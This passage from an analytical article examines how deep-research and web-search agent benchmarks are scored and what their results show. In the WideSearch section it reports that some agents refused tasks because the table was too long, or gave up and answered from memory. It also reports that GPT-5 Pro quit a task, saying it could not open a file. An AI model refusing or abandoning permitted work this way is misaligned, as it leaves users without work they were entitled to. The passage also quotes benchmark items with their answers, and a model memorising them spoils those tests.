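The fully correct rates have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the top two are effectively tied on that measure. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5 gave slightly more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but its F1 is lower because it failed completely more often.

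The Gemini agent's F1 is about 16 points higher than its fully correct rate. Google's team call this gap the "Last Mile Problem". It comes from partly correct answers, which made up 24% of the agent's answers and had an average F1 of about 0.66. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures are 21% and 0.67. The Gemini agent's partly correct answers more often missed something (13.7% of all prompts) than found everything but included wrong items (10.3%).

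### Stopping too early and listing too much

*DeepSearchQA* describes one failure in which GPT-5 Pro stopped prematurely. The task was to find the codes of US airports whose punctuality had improved. The agent found an Excel file that seemed to contain all the data, but replied that it couldn't open Excel files and gave up. The Gemini agent came across the same data, kept searching elsewhere and got part of the answer.

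OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran *DeepSearchQA* in August 2026 and published another case. The agent had to name the universities that were in all three of these QS rankings for 2021: the world top 20, the US top 10 and the top 10 for arts and humanities. It never searched specifically for the US ranking. With a stated confidence of 55%, it answered "Harvard" and "Yale", which were both correct, but it missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. Its precision was therefore 1, its recall 0.4 and its F1 0.57. OpenRouter counts only fully correct answers, so it gave this one zero.

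A list can also be too long because the agent skipped a step. Another prompt in *DeepSearchQA* was to list the botanists with papers in an Oxford library's collection who had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found all the botanists but didn't filter out the professors correctly. Google's team call this a stopping failure, although only the last filter was missing. If GPT-5 Pro left every professor in, its answer would be classed as hedging even though it hadn't hedged.

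### More attempts and more searches

Running the Gemini agent several times on each prompt raised its fully correct rate from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. Google's team don't explain how they got one result from several attempts. If they counted a prompt as solved whenever any attempt was right, a user would need to know which attempt was right to get the same rate.

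On that reading, the gains are also smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent. With a 67.2% chance of success on every prompt, two independent attempts would solve 89% of the prompts and eight would solve almost all of them. The agent must therefore be failing repeatedly on the same prompts.

Allowing more searches within one attempt has a larger effect. In OpenRouter's runs of *DeepSearchQA*, Claude Opus 5 with the search engine Parallel got 34.8% of the prompts fully correct when limited to one search turn, 58.0% with five and 77.0% with 25. The cost per question rose from $0.12 to $0.74 and then $3.32. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, with Perplexity's search engine and 25 turns, got 73.0% fully correct for $0.10 per question. But OpenRouter tested Luna on only 100 prompts, so its score has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the two models may be equally accurate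 in these setups.

### Is DeepSearchQA near its ceiling?

In February 2026 Anthropic reported an F1 of 91.3% on DeepSearchQA for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone and 92.5% when it used subagents. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 40.2% in Kaggle's run, but much of the difference may come from the test conditions. Anthropic gave its models up to 10 million tokens per question, let them run code, and automatically summarized the history whenever it grew too long.

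Scores have since risen more slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 94.4% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 94.2% for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generation, released in June. The *DeepSearchQA* page of the score-listing site LLM Reference lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 95.0% in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, also from July, still plots F1 against cost. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, covers two other search tests and omits DeepSearchQA without giving a reason.

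These recent reports give only the average F1, so the share of fully correct answers is unknown. An F1 of 95% would mean that 95% of the answers were fully correct only if all the others scored zero. If the imperfect answers instead scored 0.66 each, as in January, about 85% would be fully correct. OpenRouter's 77.0% can't be used as a substitute, because its agents could read only the excerpts in the search results, not the pages themselves.

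Some of the remaining errors may also be in the reference answers. Three reviewers will catch most mistakes, but *DeepSearchQA* doesn't estimate how many they missed, and at a score of 95% even a few would matter.

### WideSearch: filling in a whole table

Scores on WideSearch, a benchmark from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are much further from the maximum. Each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, gives the agent a question and the column headings of a table to fill in. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, describe the work as easy for a person but overwhelming in amount. One task asks for every concert that Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. Its reference table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. The average is 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for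 the Chinese ones.

The tasks come from real users' queries. ByteDance's team discarded any that a model could answer completely without the web, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or by consulting fewer than ten pages. In a sample of 100 remaining tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 pages per task.

To score a table, a program first matches the table's rows to the reference rows by a key column, which is the date in the concert table. It then compares the cells, using fixed rules for dates and numbers and GPT-4.1 for entries that can be worded differently, such as venue names. The main score, the success rate, is the share of tables with every cell correct and no missing or extra rows. Row F1 counts a row as correct only if all its cells are, and item F1 counts each cell separately.

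A worked case in OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a page of results from August, shows how far these scores can differ. The task was to list the abortion clinics open in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with five columns of details. The reference has six rows, or 30 cells. The agent returned three rows, or 15 cells, and got everything right except one clinic's Saturday hours. The scores are

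$$\text{item } F_1 = \frac{2 \times 14}{15+30} = 0.62, \qquad \text{row } F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{3+6} = 0.44, \qquad \text{success} = 0$$

The table below gives Wong and colleagues' results, in percent, for two models and for people working alone. The model scores are averages over four runs.

| Who filled in the table | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
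| OpenAI o3, with subagents | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| OpenAI o3, alone | 4.5 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with subagents | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alone | 2.3 | 31.7 | 57.9 |

The human success rate is based on only 20 tasks, so it corresponds to four perfect tables. The best success rate of any system was 5.1%, though the conference version, *WideSearch* (2026), reports a best of 7%. Using subagents raised item F1 for every model, but it also led to far more searching. With Claude Sonnet 4, searches per task rose from 8 to 28, so, as with MARCA, it is hard to separate the benefit of delegation from that of extra searches.

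Recall was lower than precision in every part of the test, so missing entries were a bigger problem than wrong ones. Wong and colleagues found that some agents searched for only part of what the question asked, or gave up after one failed search and answered from memory. Some refused the task because the table would be too long.

### Why almost no table is perfect

A small error rate is enough to spoil a large table. If each of $n$ cells has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the probability that the whole table is right is $p^n$. For 50 cells at 98% each,

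$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so nearly two thirds of the tables contain a mistake. With 939 cells, the English average, the same accuracy would give a perfect table about six times in a billion. Even 99.9% accuracy would give only 39%, and for the Taylor Swift table 7%.

Retrying raises item scores but rarely produces a fully correct table. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, up to 128 times on each task and kept its best score. Its item F1 rose to nearly 80%, but the share of tables it got completely right at least once stayed below 20%. One reason is that the attempts are never combined. If one attempt misses the first ten rows of a 50-row table and another misses the last ten, the two together contain every row, but each is scored as incomplete. Picking the best attempt also requires the reference table, which a real user wouldn't have.

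The other reason is that the model could hardly ever complete most of the tables. Its average success rate over four attempts per task was 1.1%. If it had had that chance of completing every table perfectly on each attempt, it would have done so for 76% of them at least once in 128 attempts. The 1.1% is doubtful, because Wong and colleagues also report that Kimi K2 solved 6.0% of the tables at least once in four attempts, which requires an average of at least 1.5%. A higher average would make the shortfall larger.

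Real errors aren't independent, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best item F1 in OpenRouter's August results, 84.0%, and got 21 of 100 tables entirely right. If each cell had an independent 84% chance of being correct, even a table of 100 cells would be perfect only about three times in 100 million. Errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the tables, as happens when an agent misses one page and loses a whole block of rows.

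This also explains how two systems can score similarly on one measure but not the other. With the same search engine and budget, Claude Opus 5 had an item F1 of only 68.2% but completed 20.2% of its tables. It completed almost as many tables as GPT-5.6 Sol but did much worse on the rest.

Similar gaps appear between item and row scores. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean test from 2026, reports one result with an item F1 of 92.8% but a row F1 of 53.7%, because a single wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong.

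### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the user will do with the list. A researcher who plans to read every paper an agent finds can discard the irrelevant ones but won't see the ones it missed, so recall matters most. If a company will write to everyone on a list without checking it, precision matters more. F1 is a reasonable compromise for comparing agents when nobody knows how people will use the results. For a directory of clinics, row F1 is more realistic than item F1, because a correct address is little help to a patient if the opening hours listed with it are wrong.

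Some uses need the whole table to be right. One prompt in *DeepSearchQA* asks which of certain EU countries transported the least freight in 2022. The Gemini agent identified the right countries but estimated some of the tonnages, and its ranking was wrong. A missing row can also make a count or total wrong.

However, the success rate is a poor guide to progress while scores are very low. o3 scores 5.1% with subagents and 4.5% alone, a difference of about one table in 200. The success rate is also the measure most sensitive to mistakes in the reference. If one reference cell in 1,000 were wrong, 61% of tables with 939 cells would contain an error. An agent that got everything right would fail on all the tables with errors, but its item F1 would fall by only about 0.1 points.

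### What a score for the final answer hides

As with MARCA, a correct final answer may not come from the search. One prompt in *DeepSearchQA* asks in which of the four years from 2020 to 2023 Nvidia's share price rose by more than 125% while the US economy grew by more than 2.5%. There are only 15 possible non-empty answers, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. A model that remembers the share price could do much better without opening a page. Likewise, an agent could answer the vaccination prompt with data from the wrong year and still name the right countries.

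WideSearch's large tables make lucky guesses almost impossible, but models may still be able to answer from memory. ByteDance's team removed a task only if a model could complete the whole table without searching, so tasks that a model could mostly complete from memory would have stayed. Newer models may also know more. In OpenRouter's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an item F1 of 79.8% with a single search turn and 84.0% with 25. The high score with a single turn could be due to good search results or to memory.

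## ResearchRubrics and later tests: weighted checklists for long reports

Unlike a WideSearch table, a long report has no single correct version. Two good reports on whether to change careers can recommend different jobs and cite different studies. So a checklist has to describe what any good report would contain. Whoever writes it must decide which unstated expectations count, how much each one matters, and which mistakes to penalize.

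StepFun, a Chinese AI company, considered most requests too open-ended for checklists. Its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that used them for only 40 questions, all in law and finance, where experts could write questions with a limited range of good answers. For 70 everyday questions, people compared two reports side by side instead. Under StepFun's rules, each checklist item should test a single requirement, and items shouldn't overlap, because one omission would then lose points twice. Items should also be verifiable, which rules out judging whether a discussion is "sufficient and comprehensive", since that is a matter of the grader's taste.

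Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also wrote checklists for open requests in *ResearchRubrics*. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

### Who wrote the items

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts and 2,593 checklist items, with between 20 and 43 items for each prompt. The prompts cover subjects such as machine learning, history, business planning, consumer advice and creative writing. Ideas for them came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The average prompt is 88 words, and the longest is 315.

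Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted the prompt and its checklist. The second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and the third reviewed the result independently and made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the items, and the project took more than 2,800 hours. Sharma and colleagues call these people "experts", meaning that they have a strong background in science or technology and are good at designing tasks. Participants chose subjects they knew, but a history checklist may still leave out something a historian would look for.

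The items fall into six categories:

| Category | Example of a met item |
|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | Asked to compare two products and recommend one, the report does both |
| Implicit requirements | A report on a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs, though nobody asked |
| Synthesis of information | A summary of several studies identifies the overall trend |
| Use of references | A survey of research cites the key papers for its claims |
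| Communication quality | A blog post for the public avoids jargon |
| Instruction following | A summary omits a topic that the user excluded |

Most of the checklist consists of explicit and implicit requirements. The implicit ones are the biggest difference from MARCA and DeepSearchQA, where the question defines what belongs in the answer. Here the agent has to infer what the user would want to know, and its guess may differ from the checklist author's without being worse.

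### Weights, penalties and the score

Each item has a weight from −5 to +5. Items at +4 or +5 are mandatory, and a report that misses one counts as fundamentally flawed. Items from +1 to +3 are optional. Negative items describe mistakes, from a minor tangent (−1) to an error that makes the report harmful or its reasoning invalid (−4 or −5).

The judge marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the verdict gives it a mark $m_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0, the score for the report is

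$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator contains only the positive weights, so a perfect report with no errors scores 1. For a negative item, "satisfied" means that the report makes the mistake. Take a checklist with four items:

| Item | Weight | Verdict | With partial credit | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A required comparison | +5 | Met | +5 | +5 |
| An important cost | +3 | Partly met | +1.5 | 0 |
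| A useful detail | +2 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| A serious error | −4 | Present | −4 | −4 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 1 |
| Score (total divided by 10) | | | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The error cancels most of the report's credit for its required comparison. A report that made the error and met none of the other criteria would score −0.40.

Dropping partial credit can also raise the score. If the report had made the serious error only in part, it would score 0.45 with partial credit and 0.50 without, because a partial error would then count as no error.

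A real checklist has about 26 items, so each one affects the score less. If the positive weights add up to 80, the same error lowers the score by 5 points out of 100, as does missing a +4 item. A report can therefore score 95% while missing a "mandatory" item, even though a report without it is supposed to be unfit for use. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% may mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or merely a lack of polish. Readers need separate results for the mandatory items to tell which.

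### What the first three systems missed

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial deep research products, which are search agents that write long reports.

| Product | Score with partial credit | Without | Average report length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 7,519 words |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 6,270 words |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 1,829 words |

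Partial credit adds 6 to 8 points. A partly met item earns half its weight, so if few of the errors were partial, the reports must have partly met items worth roughly 12% to 16% of the available total.

Gemini's lead over OpenAI is probably too small to be meaningful. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 20 points from prompt to prompt, the average difference over 101 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, three times Gemini's lead. Perplexity's deficit of about 10 points is well outside that margin.

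Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. Sharma and colleagues calculated each category's share of the failed items for each prompt, then averaged those shares over the prompts that had the category. A category with many items will therefore tend to have a large share of the failures even if its items are no harder than the rest. Suppose a checklist has 12 implicit items, of which 4 fail, and 2 items about references, which both fail. Implicit requirements make up two thirds of the failures, although the report met 8 of the 12 implicit items and neither of the reference items.

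The weights show that mandatory items accounted for most failures on explicit requirements and synthesis, while most failures on implicit requirements involved optional items. The products usually covered the obvious unstated expectations but missed the finer ones.

Sharma and colleagues also sorted the prompts by how many dependent reasoning steps they require, and found that scores fell as the number of steps rose. They describe the drops as sharp, but the differences are small. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores without partial credit for the 36 prompts that need four or more steps: 59.6% for Gemini, 57.5% for OpenAI and 47.5% for Perplexity. These are only 1 to 2 points below each product's overall score, which implies a gap of 2 to 3 points between these prompts and the rest. With so few prompts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. On the 13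 prompts that combine the most topics, Gemini and OpenAI scored 5 to 7 points below their overall averages, but Perplexity scored 2 points above its own.

### Are the failures architectural?

Because all three products failed in similar ways, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the cause is "architectural". They think the problem lies in how current systems represent complex information, and that incremental improvements won't fix it.

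Three products from the same year are weak evidence for this. They could share a weakness because their makers trained them in similar ways, or because they all follow a similar routine of searching and then writing. The test could also produce the pattern, since every product faced the same large number of implicit items.

A better experiment keeps the language model fixed and changes only the workflow. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops the LongCat models, reported one in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). In the simpler workflow, LongCat-2.0 searched in a loop and then wrote the whole report in one go. In the new one, three planners independently read some sources and each proposed a plan. Further steps merged the plans, checked for missing questions and revised the result. Separate researchers then investigated and wrote one section each, and editors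 removed overlaps. LongCat-2.0 scored 60.3% on ResearchRubrics with the simpler workflow and 71.9% with the new one. A newer LongCat model scored 79.8% with the new workflow.

Planning seems to matter most. On a subset of the prompts, replacing the full planning stage with one planner and one reviser lowered the score by 4.7 points, while leaving out the editors lowered it by 1.1. On another subset, merging three plans instead of using one raised the score for implicit requirements from 82.2% to 87.1%. Several planners are more likely to think of a requirement the user didn't state, and a written plan keeps it from being forgotten before the report is finished.

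Meituan also tested three commercial products from 2026, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as the selected models. The scores are percentages.

| Category | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | 76.4 | 83.6 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
| Implicit requirements | 60.3 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
| Synthesis | 60.4 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 78.9 |
| References | 32.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
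| Instruction following | 62.4 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 66.3 |
| Communication | 59.6 | 64.2 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Overall | 64.9 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 79.8 |

ChatGPT's score is at least 7.5 points above either of OpenAI's two 2025 scores. Gemini's score falls between its two older ones, so it shows no clear progress. All four systems still score 7 to 16 points lower on implicit requirements and synthesis than on explicit requirements. But the weakest category is references for Gemini and communication for the other three.

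A newer model does not guarantee a higher score on ResearchRubrics. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reports that Kimi K3 scored 58.0% with the paper's own search tools. That is below what Gemini and OpenAI's products scored in 2025 without partial credit, although Kimi K3 does very well on DeepSearchQA. The results used different tools and grading, so the comparison is rough.

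LongCat-2.0's gain of almost 12 points without any change to the model counts against the idea that the models themselves can't do this work. The inference holds up better if "architectural" refers to the workflow around the model. Even then, switching to a newer model in the same workflow added another 8 points, which looks like the incremental progress that Sharma and colleagues doubted would help.

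LongCat's score may be somewhat inflated. Meituan compared versions of its workflow on some of the ResearchRubrics prompts before scoring the final system on all 101. It also trains its models on research tasks whose checklists include implicit requirements and negative items, as those of ResearchRubrics do, so some of the improvement could come from skill at satisfying checklists.

### RubricAtlas: requirements from many expert reports

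A checklist written for one prompt reflects what a few people thought of. For *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), mostly at StepFun, instead looked for the questions that professionals keep asking. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and earn their value. A typical type contains 30 reports, each on a different company, industry or policy.

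A language model breaks each report down into the questions it addresses and matches equivalent questions across reports. It generally drops questions that appear in fewer than three reports. The remaining questions, with company names and dates removed, form a checklist for that type of report. RubricAtlas calls a question "consensus" if most reports of the type address it and "differentiating" if fewer do. Each question has several Targets, which are results that a good analysis should deliver, and each Target has yes-or-no checkpoints. The full collection has 921 questions, 2,784 Targets and 8,160 checkpoints.

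One question for oil and gas producers is which verifiable strengths give the company an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. Its three Targets require strengths with figures a reader can check, a comparison with named competitors, and the conditions that would preserve or erode the advantage. The comparison also has a negative criterion, which applies if the report uses an industry average instead.

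A Target's score is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes, or zero if the negative criterion applies. A question's score $t_q$ is the average over its Targets, and the report's score is

$$T = 100\,\frac{\sum_q w_q t_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

with a weight $w_q$ of 10 for consensus questions and 20 for differentiating ones. Suppose each Target in the oil and gas question has three checkpoints. A report passes all three for the first Target, two for the comparison and one for the last, but it compares the company with an industry average. Its score for the question is $(1 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{3})/3 = 0.44$, instead of 0.67 without the negative criterion. A penalty in ResearchRubrics reduces the score of the whole report, whereas this one cancels only the credit for the analysis that went wrong. It rarely applies: the two judges triggered it in about 1% of cases or fewer.

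Averaging at each level also means that a question with 15 checkpoints counts no more than one with five, so an author can't increase a topic's effect on the score by writing more checkpoints for it.

### How ten models did on the Chinese tasks

The tasks are 99 requests in Chinese, one for each type. Ten models answered them using the same search tools, and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, graded the reports separately. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 98 tasks that all ten completed. The scores for consensus and differentiating questions come from the DeepSeek judge.

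| Model | DeepSeek judge | Consensus | Differentiating | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 66.1 | 50.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 | 59.4 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 42.2 |

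Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with both judges, but its lead over GLM-5.3 is within the margin of error. The gap between the top seven models and the bottom three is clearer. The GPT judge's scores were 8 points lower on average, so readers need to know which judge gave a score to interpret it.

Every model scored lower on the differentiating questions. Claude, GLM and Doubao scored almost the same on the consensus questions, but Doubao trailed Claude by more than 6 points on the differentiating ones. Doubao covered the standard analyses about as well as Claude but less often added those that only some professionals include.

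Claude averaged 53 searches and 50 pages read per report, compared with 13 and 5 for Gemini. More searching was only weakly associated with higher scores. Across all reports on the same task, the correlation between the number of searches and the score was 0.26 with the DeepSeek judge and 0.18 with the GPT judge.

### What a single reference report leaves out

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a checklist depends on the report behind it. A single professional report covered about 54% of the questions for its type. When they kept only the questions found in the report each task came from, the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points, partly because consensus questions, which agents answer better, make up a larger share of the questions in a single report.

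The ranking of the models changed too. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.60 between the rankings from the reduced and full checklists. This means that nine of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models switched order. Removing the same number of questions at random gave a τ of 0.81, so having fewer questions explains only part of the change. With ten randomly chosen reports per type instead of one, the questions covered 96% of the full checklist and τ was 0.95.

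This is a warning for any test that takes its checklist from one expert's report, but it doesn't prove that the full checklist is the right one. A question can recur because it is important or because brokers follow the same template, and Wang and colleagues note that they measured only how often it recurs. A user who asks about one oil company may also not want everything that analysts usually cover.

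RubricAtlas also leaves accuracy out of the score. A report that names three competitors and invents their production figures can pass every checkpoint in the comparison. Wang and colleagues tried a separate check for errors and weak arguments, but left it out of the score because the two judges agreed too little about individual flaws.

### DRBench Pro: breadth and depth

DRBench Pro, from Zhejiang University and Tencent, takes its checklists from the links between Wikipedia articles. It begins with 48 articles, two in each of 24 fields. A program follows links from each article for up to three steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 selects the useful ones. The resulting tree has up to 50 links at the first step and up to five from each article after that.

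Each test case uses ten branches of a tree, and each link becomes a checklist item. For the article on roguelikes, a type of video game, one branch leads from the genre to the 1980 game Rogue, then to permadeath (a dead character stays dead), and then to save scumming, which is restoring a saved file to escape that rule. The last item requires the report to explain that some players get around permadeath this way and that others consider it cheating. The agent doesn't see the branches or the checklist, and receives a request, also written by Claude, for a history of how the genre came together.

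The 144 cases have 44,102 items, about 306 each. Plain checklist accuracy would let the outer links dominate, because 80% of the items are at the third step. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate two scores from the tree. Let $x$ be 1 if the report fully covers a link and 0 otherwise. For a link with further links below it, breadth is

$$B = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,\bar{B}$$

where $\bar{B}$ is the average breadth of the links directly below. The breadth of the case is the average over the ten branches. In a full case, the ten first-step items determine 60% of it and the 250 third-step items only 16%.

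Depth rewards following a chain. Its formula is

$$D = 0.25\,x + 0.75\,d\,(0.75 + 0.25\,x)$$

where $d$ is an average of the depth scores below, sorted from best to worst, with each weighing half as much as the one before it. One well-developed chain therefore counts for more than several thin ones. If the report skips a link, the links beyond it lose a quarter of their credit. The depth of the case is the same kind of weighted average over the branches, and overall coverage is $\sqrt{BD}$.

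For example, two branches might each have one first-step link and two links below it, making six items in all. One report covers the whole first branch and none of the second. Another covers both first-step links and one lower link.

| Report | Checklist accuracy | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch in full | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Both branches in part | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

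To test the formulas, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports. The experts' rankings agreed better with overall coverage (τ = 0.75) than with plain checklist accuracy (τ = 0.51).

### Scores on DRBench Pro

Huang and colleagues tested 16 systems. Some used their makers' own web search, and others worked in a common framework that could search only a frozen copy of Wikipedia. The table gives percentages for eight of the 16 systems.

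| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 53.7 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5 | 45.8 | 54.3 | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia only | 47.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1 | 40.0 | 54.1 | 8,987 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, own web search | 36.5 | 31.1 | 44.1 | 3,091 |
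| Gemma 4 31B, Wikipedia only | 32.0 | 30.4 | 34.8 | 630 |

Claude Opus 5 leads on both measures. A model from the same family wrote the requests and items, which could have helped Opus 5. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, Opus 5 stayed ahead, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

Reports with similar overall scores can differ widely in breadth and depth. On a question about the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade, Grok scored 40.3% overall and Perplexity 38.8%. But Grok scored 54.5% for breadth and 29.8% for depth, while Perplexity scored 27.3% and 55.2%. Grok covered most parts of Grade's career, while Perplexity covered a few of them in much more detail.

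Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher when it could search only Wikipedia than when it could search the whole web. Huang and colleagues attribute this to different ways of exploring a subject. Much of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that every item comes from Wikipedia, so an agent limited to Wikipedia searches the right source from the start.

The workflow also affected scores here. On 24 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4% in the Wikipedia framework and 57.1% in Open Deep Research, a free program from LangChain that searches the web. The higher score brought this inexpensive model close to Claude Opus 5, which scored 58.7% on the same cases. DeepSeek averaged 134 searches per report in Open Deep Research, compared with 10 in the Wikipedia framework.

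Retrieving more pages didn't always lead to a higher score. For a report on Horn & Hardart, a chain of restaurants with vending machines, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages and scored 29.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 and scored 45.5%.

### Facts that agents retrieved and left out

For seven models in the Wikipedia framework, Huang and colleagues used the same checklist items to assess both the material the agent retrieved and the report it wrote. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the items that the retrieved material fully covered.

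Qwen3.8 Max kept the most, at 65.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus the least, at 36.4%. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved more of the required breadth than its larger counterpart (52.9% against 49.4%) but included much less of it in its reports (33.8% against 44.4%), so better search would do little for a model like this.

The models left out more of the items they had retrieved as those items got further from the main subject. They kept 66% to 90% of them at the first step, but only 16% to 46% at the third. Not all of these omissions are mistakes. A history of roguelikes can be excellent without mentioning save scumming, even though the request was for more than a list of famous titles. A report that included all 300 or so links would be more like an index. No sensible report would score 100%, and nobody knows what the best possible report would score.

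### Do longer reports score higher?

Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports scored somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. Differences in length account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in those scores. The correlation was weakest for Perplexity, which wrote the shortest reports. Longer reports have room for more of the required content, but a judge might also score them more leniently, and a correlation can't separate these two effects.

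RubricAtlas tested whether judges reward length itself. Among reports on the same tasks, those twice as long scored about 6 points higher with the DeepSeek judge and 4 points higher with the GPT judge. Wang and colleagues then lengthened 30 reports by 40%, adding either irrelevant passages or repeated paragraphs. Neither judge's scores rose detectably, although the experiment was too small to exclude a gain of up to about 3 points. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the average score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge. The scores evidently depended mainly on content. Wang and colleagues didn't test on-topic padding, which is harder to spot and more like what a language model would write.

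Huang and colleagues asked seven models for reports of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by almost half, and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B wrote more than before, and its score rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. But Qwen3.7 Plus also wrote more, and its score fell. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max wrote reports of about the same length, but their scores differed by 5 points.

Length is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Grok came second on DRBench Pro with reports a fifth as long as Perplexity's. But these tests do little to discourage hedging with extra material. ResearchRubrics can penalize wordiness through its negative items, but RubricAtlas and DRBench Pro don't deduct points for the time a user spends reading a 9,000-word report.

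## SealQA and citation checks: choosing among conflicting sources

A report with invented figures can pass every checkpoint in RubricAtlas, because few checklists record where an agent got its facts. There are two main ways to test whether an agent chose reliable evidence. SealQA uses questions that an agent will get wrong if it trusts the wrong page. DeepResearch Bench checks a report's claims against the pages it cites.

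### Questions that mislead a search

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues at Virginia Tech, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) tests models on questions written to look natural but bring up conflicting, outdated or irrelevant pages in a search engine. Six researchers spent eight months on the test, and each question took over an hour. The writer of each question had to give a single answer, link to pages that support it, and label the expected search results as conflicting (right and misleading answers together) or unhelpful (no right answer at all). Two or more reviewers and then an expert checked each question. About a quarter of the answers typically change within a year, so each question has a date for its next review.

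The main part, SEAL-0, has 111 questions. Pham and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Meta's Llama 4 Scout all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without web access. SEAL-HARD adds difficult questions that missed this threshold, for a total of 254. LONGSEAL uses the same 254 questions but replaces the search with a set of documents. One document contains or implies the answer, and the rest are distractors.

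GPT-4o mini marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer may express doubt, but it is incorrect if it includes a wrong detail. For example, if the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha", then "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. Adding extra guesses therefore doesn't raise the score as it does under checklist accuracy. The grader agreed with human ratings on 98 of 100 answers.

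### The most recent prize

One question asks for the most recent award that the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on deep neural networks. The answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, but most search results are about their better-known 2018 Turing Award.

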